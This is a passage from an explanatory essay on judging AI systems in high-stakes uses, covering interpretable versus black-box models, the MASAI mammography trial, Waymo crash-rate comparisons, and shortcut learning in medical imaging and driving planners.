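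Caruana and colleagues compared the AUC of five models on pneumonia and on a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The last two models in the table are opaque because each combines many decision trees.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
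| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The table does not include the neural network from the 1990s. That network led logistic regression by about 0.02, which would put it at roughly 0.86, level with the best additive model. But this comparison leaves out the patients on whom the networks had led by 0.09, so it only shows that an interpretable model matched a neural network where the network's lead was small.

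Deleting the asthma graph doesn't show how dangerous pneumonia is for asthmatic patients who stay at home. The records contain few such patients, so a specialist has to judge the risk. Whether the graph is wrong depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022) notes that the original model works well for a health insurer, which wants to know how many patients will die under the care they normally get.

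### Rudin's case against black boxes

Rudin thinks developers of systems for high-stakes decisions should build interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. She has worked on problems in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, and writes that she has not yet found one that needed a black box.

One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 pieces of information, and its owner keeps the formula secret. On data from Broward County in Florida, a model with three rules had similar error rates. The simpler model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences.

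Another example reverses the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Rudin helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some dating from the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the team's choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading the models' results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. After several rounds of corrections, the most accurate models were simple ones.

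Rudin also gives a general reason to expect that accurate interpretable models exist. Many different models usually fit a limited amount of data about equally well, and she calls these models a Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes at least one model that people can understand. She suspects that such sets are common, because very different methods often achieve similar accuracy on the same data.

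Finding the simple model can be hard, so Rudin makes simplicity part of what the training program looks for. For a list of rules, the program minimises

(share of training cases the model gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the accuracy that the developer would give up to have one rule fewer. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when it reduces errors by at least one percentage point. The developer therefore has to state how much accuracy an easier model is worth.

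She proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. This is easier to defend because it forces someone to try an interpretable model but leaves the authority free to decide that the gap in accuracy is too large.

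The Rashomon argument is a good reason to look for an interpretable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. There might be thousands of accurate models for reading chest X-rays and none that a radiologist could follow, since they all start from pixels that mean nothing individually. Rudin responds by letting each field define interpretability for itself. That makes her claim harder to refute, and under a loose enough definition, models that tell users very little would count as interpretable.

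Even a model with a simple form can be hard to understand if it is large. The additive model for hospital readmission had more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues showed only the six that added most to each patient's risk, and a doctor is unlikely to read the rest. The public policy study that found no trade-off also found that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain.

A readable rule can also be wrong. The asthma rule was easy to read, but it was a danger to patients until someone with medical knowledge objected to it. *FlagGAM* (2026), which introduces a rule-based additive model, warns that the model's rules may reflect bias or measurement errors and that nobody should use them as diagnostic thresholds until specialists have checked them.

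Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more computing and expert time to build, and that many organisations have nobody trained to build them. She thinks the effort is worthwhile when a flawed model could do serious harm. Her view is reasonable for a national screening programme, but a small hospital may have to choose among the products on sale. These are likely to be black boxes, because a company can't easily charge for a few simple rules that anyone could copy.

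### Patient records, images and text

Recent comparisons on tables of patient data mostly support Rudin. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, from logistic regression to large pretrained networks for tabular data, on identifying which of 442,067 people in a US health survey said they had had a heart attack. The interpretable model was an explainable boosting machine, a modern additive model from Microsoft Research that *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes as comparable in accuracy to leading black boxes.

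With every survey answer available, all ten models scored about 0.89. But two of the answers gave away the outcome, because they recorded an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan. Without them, all ten models scored between 0.8395 and 0.8440. The best black box scored 0.8440, the additive model 0.8430, and plain logistic regression 0.8405. Bin Tareaf and colleagues had decided in advance that a difference of less than 0.005 would not count, and the additive model was within that margin of all nine others. It also took only a tenth of a second to process 88,413 people, while the best black box took about 19 minutes.

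The choice of survey questions therefore mattered about ten times as much as the choice of model. The result is limited because the survey recorded past heart attacks that people had survived and remembered, not future ones. The models did about as well on the following year's survey, but nobody tested them on hospital records.

The same work shows why deleting a term may not remove a pattern. At the threshold chosen for screening, the additive model detected a smaller share of women's heart attacks than of men's, by an average of 12.8 percentage points. Deleting every term that involved sex narrowed the gap to 4.3 points but did not close it, because other survey answers also differ between men and women. Someone who deletes an asthma term should likewise check whether related facts, such as other lung conditions, still lower the score.

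Other comparisons on tabular data have found a gap in favour of black boxes. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box reached an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for an additive model trained on the same outcome. Given 1,000 random pairs of one positive and one negative case, the black box would rank about 17 more correctly. The paper favours keeping the black box and adding post hoc explanations, which makes sense only if those explanations can be trusted. *XNNTab* (2025) reports that an interpretable neural network beat simpler interpretable models on nearly all its datasets but was slightly less accurate than boosted trees on several. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that additive models are most likely to fall behind when an outcome depends on many facts in combination, because each term covers only one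 or two.

The evidence that interpretable systems perform as well is much weaker for images. Rudin acknowledges that deep networks brought large gains in computer vision, but she gives a counterexample, a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs. It might label a bird a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows it was trained on. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black-box networks they were built from.

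These comparisons are part of the network's own calculation, so they are not post hoc explanations. But the network also learns what counts as a resemblance, so a person can see that it matched two patches without knowing why it rated them as similar. A result on birds also doesn't establish that the method would find small tumours in mammograms. A hospital buying an image reader needs a performance comparison on the kind of medical scans it will use.

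Language models have no close interpretable equivalent. The older alternative is a system of hand-written rules, which does a much narrower job. *Beyond Black-Box AI* (Kang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes PEIRS, a 1990s system that used about 950 rules to add comments to laboratory results. The pathologists who used it wrote and corrected the rules themselves. For dementia care, the paper proposes a hybrid in which rules check blood markers, a memory test and a brain scan, and a language model then drafts a plan from the rules' conclusion. A doctor could follow how the system reached "probable Alzheimer's disease", but not why the language model wrote the plan it did.

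Kang and colleagues also cite a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning on written cases. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the trial is weak evidence about current models. The trial also compared the language model with doctors' usual reference sources, not with an interpretable system. The case for the hybrid therefore depends on what doctors can do with its output rather than on evidence that it gets more diagnoses right.

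### Modular and end-to-end driving

A driving system also has to work from camera images, so the choice is usually between a modular system and a single trained network. The modular system is easier to inspect after a failure, but *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) points out that hand-written planning rules can make the car too cautious and may need reworking for new situations. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a module can score well on its own test without improving the car's driving. For example, a detector might find almost every object in a scene but miss the cyclist who matters most to the car's next move.

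Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026) argue in *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* that explaining each module separately does not make the whole system transparent. Modular and end-to-end designs have also grown more alike. Many end-to-end systems now produce internal maps of lanes and nearby vehicles, but their developers train these parts together to improve the final driving plan.

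Researchers often compare planners in CARLA, a driving simulator with a public leaderboard. Its driving score is based on the share of the route completed, with a penalty for each infraction. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn changed the training of TCP, an existing end-to-end planner that uses one front camera, so that different parts of its network responded to different small areas of the image and an engineer could see which areas contributed to a command. They report that the modified planner committed fewer infractions and completed more of the route than the leading systems they compared it with, some of which used several cameras and laser sensors.

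On this benchmark, making an end-to-end planner easier to interpret did not make it drive worse, and adding a layer of human-named concepts to another planner barely changed its driving scores. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn's change to their planner also stops the network from relying on redundant features. This could improve its driving even if nobody examined the network, so we can't conclude that interpretability made the planner safer.

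These results do not show whether modular or end-to-end driving systems perform better, because the leading rivals were end-to-end systems too. Companies keep many of their systems secret, and Guan and colleagues left out proprietary systems whose makers had published too little for a comparison. They also warn against comparing scores from different kinds of test.

The simplest test of a driving planner, open-loop testing, compares the planner's intended path with what a human driver did in a recording. The planner never has to recover from its own mistakes. It can also do well by relying on the car's current speed and direction and making little use of the cameras. If the human driver waited at a junction and the planner would have crossed safely, the test counts that as an error. NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, uses recordings from real sensors and measures more than similarity to a human driver,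 but the other road users do not react to the car.

In a closed-loop simulator such as CARLA, the car's actions affect what happens next, but the images and traffic are artificial. The combined score can also hide important differences. A planner that finishes a route with a penalty multiplier of 0.8 gets the same score as one that stops after 80% of the route without breaking any rule, although the first may have hit something. Guan and colleagues cite the Fail2Drive benchmark, on which strong planners performed much worse when the conditions changed. None of these scores is a crash rate, so a planner that leads by five points may still be more dangerous on a real road.

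### The comparison to require

Before accepting a black box, a decision-maker should ask for a direct comparison with an interpretable model. Both models should be trained on the same data, predict the same outcome and be tested on the same cases. For driving, that means the same sensors, routes and traffic, with collisions counted separately from minor infractions. Someone who wants the interpretable model to succeed should build it, because a company selling a black box has an incentive to compare it with a weak alternative. Rudin questions the fairness of comparing a decision tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018.

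The decision-maker should also state the smallest difference that would matter before anyone sees the results, as Bin Tareaf and colleagues did. Their margin of 0.005 is not a standard for everyone, and a difference in AUC doesn't say how many patients would be harmed. For a screening system, it is more useful to set both models to give the same number of false alarms and then count the cases each one misses. The extra harm from choosing the interpretable model is roughly

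N × q × (s_B − s_I) × h

where N is the number of people screened, q is the share who have the disease, s_B and s_I are the shares of cases that the black box and the interpretable model catch, and h is the average harm from a missed case.

Suppose a clinic screens 20,000 people a year for an eye disease that 2% of them have. If the black box catches 90% of cases and the interpretable model 87%, the interpretable model misses 12 more people a year. If all 12 can safely wait until their next screening, the clinic might accept this in return for a model whose faults its staff can find. But if one missed patient in four loses their sight, three more people would lose their sight each year with the interpretable model, and the clinic would need a very good reason to choose it.

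That reason could be a fault like the asthma rule, but its harm is harder to estimate, because nobody knows which faults an opaque model contains. The pneumonia researchers had to weigh a measured loss of accuracy against dangers they could only guess at. Their choice would have been much easier if they had already had an additive model as accurate as the network.

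## How to show that a system works without knowing why

When no interpretable model performs as well, the case for a black box depends on measuring what it does. Developers can do this cheaply on old data or at great expense with real patients and on real roads. They can answer some questions only with the expensive tests, so a decision-maker needs to know which kind of test a claim is based on.

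### Six kinds of evidence

Testing on stored data costs the least. Developers set aside some cases with known answers, train the system on the rest and count its mistakes on the cases they set aside. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, used old scans to study interval cancers, which are breast cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening. An AI system gave a risk score from 1 to 10 to each earlier mammogram from 429 Swedish women with such cancers. A high score suggests the system could have helped a radiologist find the cancer sooner. But the radiologist might have seen the suspicious area and dismissed it, and the test could not measure false alarms because every woman in it had cancer.

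External validation means testing a system on data from places or people that played no part in building it. A widely used sepsis warning score failed this kind of test, but mammography software has done better. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in Norway's breast screening programme, three commercial systems reached AUCs between 0.921 and 0.928, and a model trained on the programme's own scans reached 0.925. Being developed elsewhere therefore does not seem to have made the commercial systems perform worse, provided that their developers had not also trained them on Norwegian scans.

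In silent running, the system processes each new patient's data, but the staff treating the patient do not see the output. The hospital learns how many alarms to expect in a normal week and whether the software can handle late or missing data. It is harder to learn whether the alarms are right, because a patient flagged only by the system may never have the examination needed to check. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the ScreenTrustCAD study addressed this problem. Radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's results, but any scan the AI scored above a set threshold went to a joint discussion, even if no radiologist had flagged it. Engineers can also run driving software silently while a person drives, but this has the same weakness as open-loop testing.

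A hospital can find out whether a system would be an improvement by comparing it with human performance, but only if the comparison is fair to the people. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) examined the screening scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Radiologists who re-read the scans found visible signs of cancer in 37 and nothing abnormal in the other 82. By definition, the original screening had missed all 119 cancers, so any system that flagged even one of them would beat the original readers on this set. A fair comparison would also include the cancers that those readers had caught.

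A randomised trial assigns patients at random to care with or without the system, so a clear difference in results must come from the system or the way staff used it. The results also reflect the effects of doctors' mistakes, such as ignoring a correct alarm, which a test of the software alone cannot measure. But a trial can take years, and its result may not hold in another hospital or after the system is updated.

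Once a product is in general use, patient outcome records can cover far more people than a trial and reveal rarer harms. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* examines this kind of use in Germany. However, a fair comparison group is hard to find. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, cites two studies without random assignment in which cancer detection was 17% and 18% higher with AI support. If radiologists in such a study choose when to use the software, they may use it more often for women who are more likely to have cancer, which would produce a difference in detection even if the software had no effect.

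### False alarms and small samples

Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 are ill. The system catches 90% of the ill people (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the healthy ones (its specificity).

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ill people | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 healthy people | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are right, or about 15%. If the developer had tested the same system on 100 ill and 100 healthy people, it would have raised 90 true alarms and 5 false ones, so about 95% would have been right. Both figures are correct, but the hospital can use only the first to estimate how many healthy people it will have to examine again. Whether 495 false alarms are too many depends on whether the next step is a biopsy or a second look at a photograph.

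The sensitivity of 90% is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from only 100 ill people. A simple formula for the 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the result reasonably well, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the measured share and n is the number of cases. With p = 0.9 and n = 100, the interval runs from 84% to 96%. A more accurate formula for small samples gives 83% to 94%, so the system might miss 6 ill people in every 100 or it might miss 17. The specificity is accurate to within half a percentage point, because it comes from 9,900 people.

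A clinic choosing between a black box that catches 90% of cases of a disease and an interpretable model that catches 87% probably could not tell which catches more from only 100 cases. To halve the uncertainty, it would need 400 cases, which means screening 40,000 people if one in a hundred has the disease.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial had to be very large for the same reason. Researchers at Lund University and their colleagues ran it within Sweden's national screening programme. They randomly assigned 105,934 women, aged 40 to 74, to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, a commercial AI system first scored each scan from 1 to 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One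 radiologist then read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Its makers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 scans, according to The ASCO Post, a cancer news outlet. At least one person read every mammogram, so the trial tested the software as an aid and provides no direct evidence about a system that clears women on its own.

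The researchers published their results in stages. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 in the control group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. They called back 2.2% of women for further tests, against 2.0% in the control group, and the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. The reading workload fell by 44%, from two readings per woman to roughly 1.1.

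Jessie Gommers of Radboud University Medical Centre and her colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). The table combines these results with detection rates from a separate analysis of the trial.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
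| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI mainly tested whether more cancers would be missed when most women had only one reader. It was a non-inferiority trial, in which researchers decide beforehand how much worse a result they could tolerate and then check whether the data rule out anything worse. HealthDay (2026) reported that the interval cancer rate passed this test. The rate was also 12% lower with AI support, but that means roughly 82 cancers instead of 93 in groups of about 53,000 women, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

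Some of the more dangerous interval cancers were also rarer. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, reports 16% fewer invasive interval cancers, and AusDoc reports 21% fewer large tumours. These results are encouraging, but they come from even smaller numbers of women.

The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is easy to misread. In this trial, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus the interval cancers. For the AI group, this is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. With AI support, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. If all the extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers should have fallen by much more. Most of the extra cancers would probably have gone unnoticed at least until the next screening,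 and some might never have harmed the patient.

The European panel thinks the extra detection is a benefit, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is plausible, since earlier treatment often helps, but a slow-growing cancer that would never have caused harm can have the same features. Researchers would have to follow the women for many more years to find out whether fewer of them die.

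MASAI shows that a tool can make screening more accurate without clearly improving patients' outcomes. The trial was designed to rule out harm, so this result doesn't mean the tool failed. A screening programme short of radiologists could reasonably adopt the tool because it reduces their reading work by 44% and does not appear to miss more cancers. A programme with plenty of radiologists would have less reason to change until there is evidence on deaths.

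### How many miles prove that a car is safe

Road deaths are much rarer, per mile driven, than cancers in a screening programme. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. They used an American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

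If r is the number of deaths per mile, the chance of driving m miles without any deaths is about e^(−rm). To find the distance at which that chance falls to 5%, we solve

e^(−rm) = 0.05

m = −ln(0.05) / r = 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Self-driving cars with the same death rate as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. If a fleet does so, we can be 95% confident that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years to drive that far.

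A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. If the cars were 20% safer than people, it would take around 5 billion miles to show it, because the fleet would have to record enough deaths to distinguish two similar death rates. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide sufficient evidence before the cars went on sale. Regulators therefore face a difficult choice about when to allow them onto the road. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggests that cars allowed onto the road early might improve faster and save more lives overall, but also that a bad crash could turn the public against the industry.

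The required distance also falls when human drivers are more dangerous, even if the cars are no safer. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the American road death rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At the 2022 rate of 1.34, a fleet would need only 224 million miles without a death.

Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles by March 2026, according to Quartz (2026). In September 2025 a motorcyclist died after he ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another car, which drove off, according to *Data*, a Tucson newspaper's report. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but national statistics include every death regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one. Waymo would then need about 435 million miles to show a death rate below 1.09 per 100 million miles, about twice what it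 has driven. Injuries and ordinary collisions are already common enough to compare.

### Waymo's crashes and human crashes

The most recent peer-reviewed comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues, which covers 56.7 million driverless miles. They sorted crashes into eleven types and compared Waymo's rates with human rates based on police reports and state mileage records. Waymo's advantage was largest in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

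Waymo did this research itself, and the result depends on a difficult correction. The company had to report even light contact to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), while more than half of human drivers' crashes are never reported to the police. Kusano and colleagues added an estimate of these unreported crashes to the human total. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the unreported crashes are similar to Waymo's minor ones.

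Waymo's website now covers many more miles than the 2025 journal article and reports 0.01 serious-injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) calls the company's research on more than 220 million miles peer-reviewed, but the journal article covers only about a quarter of that distance.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with the reporting problem differently in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. They read companies' reports of 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no famous name. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of them. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which drove about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. The rates in the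 table are crashes per million miles and exclude freeways.

| | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

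The 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction in crashes is 60% to 75%. For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81% (interval 68% to 89%). In Austin, Waymo had 2 crashes and human drivers would have had about 1.9 over the same distance, which is too few to conclude much. The overall human rate gives a lot of weight to Los Angeles, where Waymo had driven little, but weighting the human rates by Waymo's miles in each city changes the result little, giving a reduction of 67%.

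None of the 64 crashes was fatal. Human drivers in these areas had about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, a rate that would produce 1.1 over the distance Waymo drove. Cars as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one in three chance of no fatal crashes over that distance, so Waymo's record is very weak evidence that its cars have fewer of them.

The injury figures somewhat overstate Waymo's safety, because in 31 of the 64 crashes its car was empty and nobody inside could get hurt. Teoh and colleagues point out that this is partly a real benefit, since a crash with fewer people in it does less harm. But robotaxis could add traffic by driving around empty. With 68% fewer crashes per mile, they would cause more crashes in total only if they drove more than three times as many miles as the cars they replaced.

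Insurance claims support the same conclusion. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), an analysis of 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than among drivers in general. This was also company research, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, but claims do not depend on anyone's judgement about which crashes the police would have heard of.

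The results of Teoh and colleagues are the most convincing of these, because they come from outside the company and very little in them needs to be explained away. The underlying data are less independent, since Waymo supplied both its mileage and its crash reports. Nobody can repeat the analysis for Waymo's competitors because, as Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes, Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the need for mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies, but a company could have a reassuring mix and still crash far too often.

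### Which human driver to compare with

The human figures above include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. They are the right comparison for estimating how many crashes a city would avoid by replacing its current drivers with driverless cars, but are less suitable for judging whether a car drives well. Suppose reckless driving accounts for 10% of miles and 40% of crashes. The remaining driving then accounts for 60% of crashes over 90% of miles, a rate one third below the average. A driverless car that crashed 20% less often than average would reduce crashes overall but would still be more dangerous than a sober, attentive person. If these invented proportions were right, Waymo's 68% reduction would make its cars safer than that person. British law uses the standard of a careful and competent driver instead of the average.

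A fair benchmark also has to match the car and the place. New cars have better brakes and warning systems than old ones, so the insurance analysis also compared Waymo with people driving the latest cars. The reductions were almost as large, at 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries, which suggests that modern equipment explains little of the difference. Place matters much more. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have 0.39 serious-injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix, so a company that drove in Phoenix and compared itself with San Francisco's drivers could appear about four times as safe as it was.

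The choice of comparison can also work against Waymo. The group Impact NYC compared Waymo's record with that of New York's taxis and other for-hire cars, and concluded that Waymo had fewer injury crashes but a significantly higher rate of serious or fatal ones. Miller (2026), who writes a transport newsletter, rejects the finding as wrong. Professional drivers are a sensible benchmark for a city where driverless cars may replace taxis, but if the cars being compared drive on different streets, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the driver from the effect of the street.

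### What a good average can hide

In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars crashed far less often overall than human drivers, but their rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher. That rate was based on only three crashes, and its confidence interval ran from 62% lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high, so the study was too small to show whether cyclists were safer. Waymo's later figures, which count only crashes with injuries, are much more reassuring. Its cars had about 9 such crashes involving cyclists where human drivers would have had 65, a reduction of 86%. Even that much driving will provide little evidence about rarer situations, such as children crossing near a school, where a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old and caused minor injuries.

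MASAI's improvement in sensitivity was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density, according to Epocrates, a medical reference service. But each group contains far fewer cancers than the whole trial. If a system catches 9 of the 10 cancers in a small group, its true sensitivity there could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

Software updates can also make a trial's results out of date. MASAI used version 1.7 of ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara. When researchers compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on Norwegian scans, the share of screen-detected cancers that received the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. For interval cancers, it went from 45.0% to 44.5%. The update made the software better at recognising cancers that radiologists were already finding, but no better at recognising the ones they missed. A hospital that buys version 2.1 because of MASAI can't assume that it will work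 as version 1.7 did in the trial, even if overall accuracy has improved.

The mileage calculation has the same weakness. It assumes that neither the system nor its driving conditions change, as Lorenzo Strigini points out (quoted on an engineers' mailing list in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Under a strict reading, every update would reset the count to zero. Few engineers would require that for a small change, but somebody has to show that the change is small, which is difficult when nobody can say how the network makes its decisions.

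Safety results also may not hold on new types of road. During the IIHS study, freeways were outside the operational design domain of Waymo's driverless cars, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions in which they may operate. The study therefore did not measure the safety of the freeway service that Waymo started later. In May 2026 the company paused that service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars behaved around construction sites. NHTSA's data listed no Waymo incident in Phoenix linked to freeway construction, so a regulator who looked only at the city's crash counts would not have known about the problem.

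## How correct behaviour can hide a fault

An AI can make the right driving decision or diagnosis for a reason that will not hold next time. A crash count does not reveal this, because it records only what the car did. Some correct but unexplained outputs rest on a shortcut, a cue that appears alongside the right answer in the training data but is not what the developers meant the system to detect. Others are correct only because a separate safeguard corrected a bad choice. Still others rest on a real signal that people had never noticed.

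Shortcuts and rescues are faults even when nobody is hurt, but an unnoticed signal is not a fault and may be the best reason to use the system. A reviewer cannot use accuracy on the developer's own test cases to tell the three apart, because all of them produce right answers there.

### Shortcuts in medical images

In 2018 John Zech and his colleagues trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places. It scored 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University, which had supplied no training images.

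A program could have earned much of the higher score without examining the lungs. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, against about 1% of those from NIH. A program that rated every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient would have scored about 0.86. A network trained only to recognise the hospital was right more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was the small metal marker that technicians place in the picture to tell left from right, which varies between hospitals.

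The team then changed the mix of training images from the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same share of pneumonia cases, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from the training hospitals. When pneumonia was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network's score improved on images from the training hospitals but not on those from Indiana. A developer who checked only the training hospitals would have mistaken the effect of the shortcut for better detection of pneumonia.

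The size of the drop is uncertain because only about 40 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia. The true score there could be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.89. Accuracy fell significantly in three of the study's five comparisons between home and outside hospitals.

COVID-19 produced a more extreme case. Early in the pandemic, developers often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the collections also separated infected patients from uninfected ones. In 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee reported that networks trained on such data scored above 0.99 on images from the same collections, but between 0.7 and 0.8 on images from other hospitals. They also used a second program to alter X-rays until a network changed its answer. Many of the alterations were outside the lungs, in text markers and at the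 edges of the picture.

Both studies are old, and developers now know to check the corners of an X-ray. But covering up the markers may not be enough. In 2024 Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided refried beans or beer. The networks scored 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. Nobody expects a knee to show this, so the networks had probably picked up signs of the clinic, the X-ray machine or the patient's sex and race, all of which can be correlated with diet. If a shortcut can produce such scores on a question with no plausible medical basis, a similar score on a sensible question is weaker evidence than it appears.

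Language models that accept images have a different version of the problem, because they can sometimes answer a question about an image without seeing it. In 2025 Yu Gu and colleagues at Microsoft Research gave leading models medical questions that normally came with images, but left the images out. The models still answered many of them correctly, including some that should have been impossible without the image. The questions may have appeared in their training data, or the models may have guessed from the wording and the answer options. Either way, their scores on the complete questions overstated how well they could read a scan.

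### Learned correlations in driving

Planners for self-driving cars also learn which things tend to occur together. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) examined two end-to-end planners, GTRS and iPad, on the NAVSIM benchmark of recorded drives. GTRS scores each possible path in a fixed list separately on progress, avoiding collisions, obeying traffic lights and other criteria, then picks the path with the best total.

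Just before it scores a path, the network holds a summary of the scene as a list of numbers, x. Single numbers in that list mean little, so Motzkus and Bernhard trained a second, small network to rewrite the list as

x ≈ Dz

where each column of D is a pattern that the small network has learned, and z states how strongly each pattern is present. They used 256 patterns and allowed at most 64 to be active at once, which pushes each one towards a single recognisable meaning. To find out what a pattern meant, they looked at the scenes in which it was most active. To find out what it did, they replaced its strength with its average value and measured how much each score changed.

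A group of patterns responded to a car close ahead. They affected the collision score, as they should, but one also affected the score for obeying traffic lights. In the recordings, a car close ahead often means that traffic is waiting at a junction, so the planner had learned to use the car as evidence about the light. This usually gives the right answer, but it could give the wrong one when the light is red and the road ahead is empty. Motzkus and Bernhard showed that something other than the light influences the score, but not that GTRS runs red lights in that situation.

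The planner's average score for traffic lights was 0.9987 out of 1. According to Motzkus and Bernhard, the part of GTRS that predicts this score gives full marks to scenes with no traffic light. If the benchmark does the same, even a near-perfect average is weak evidence of how the planner behaves at red lights.

The iPad planner had the opposite weakness, since it ignored input it should have used. When Motzkus and Bernhard removed the rear camera image, none of the patterns changed. The planner could apparently do well on the benchmark without looking behind the car, so a developer could not have told from any score that it could not see a motorcycle coming up fast from the rear.

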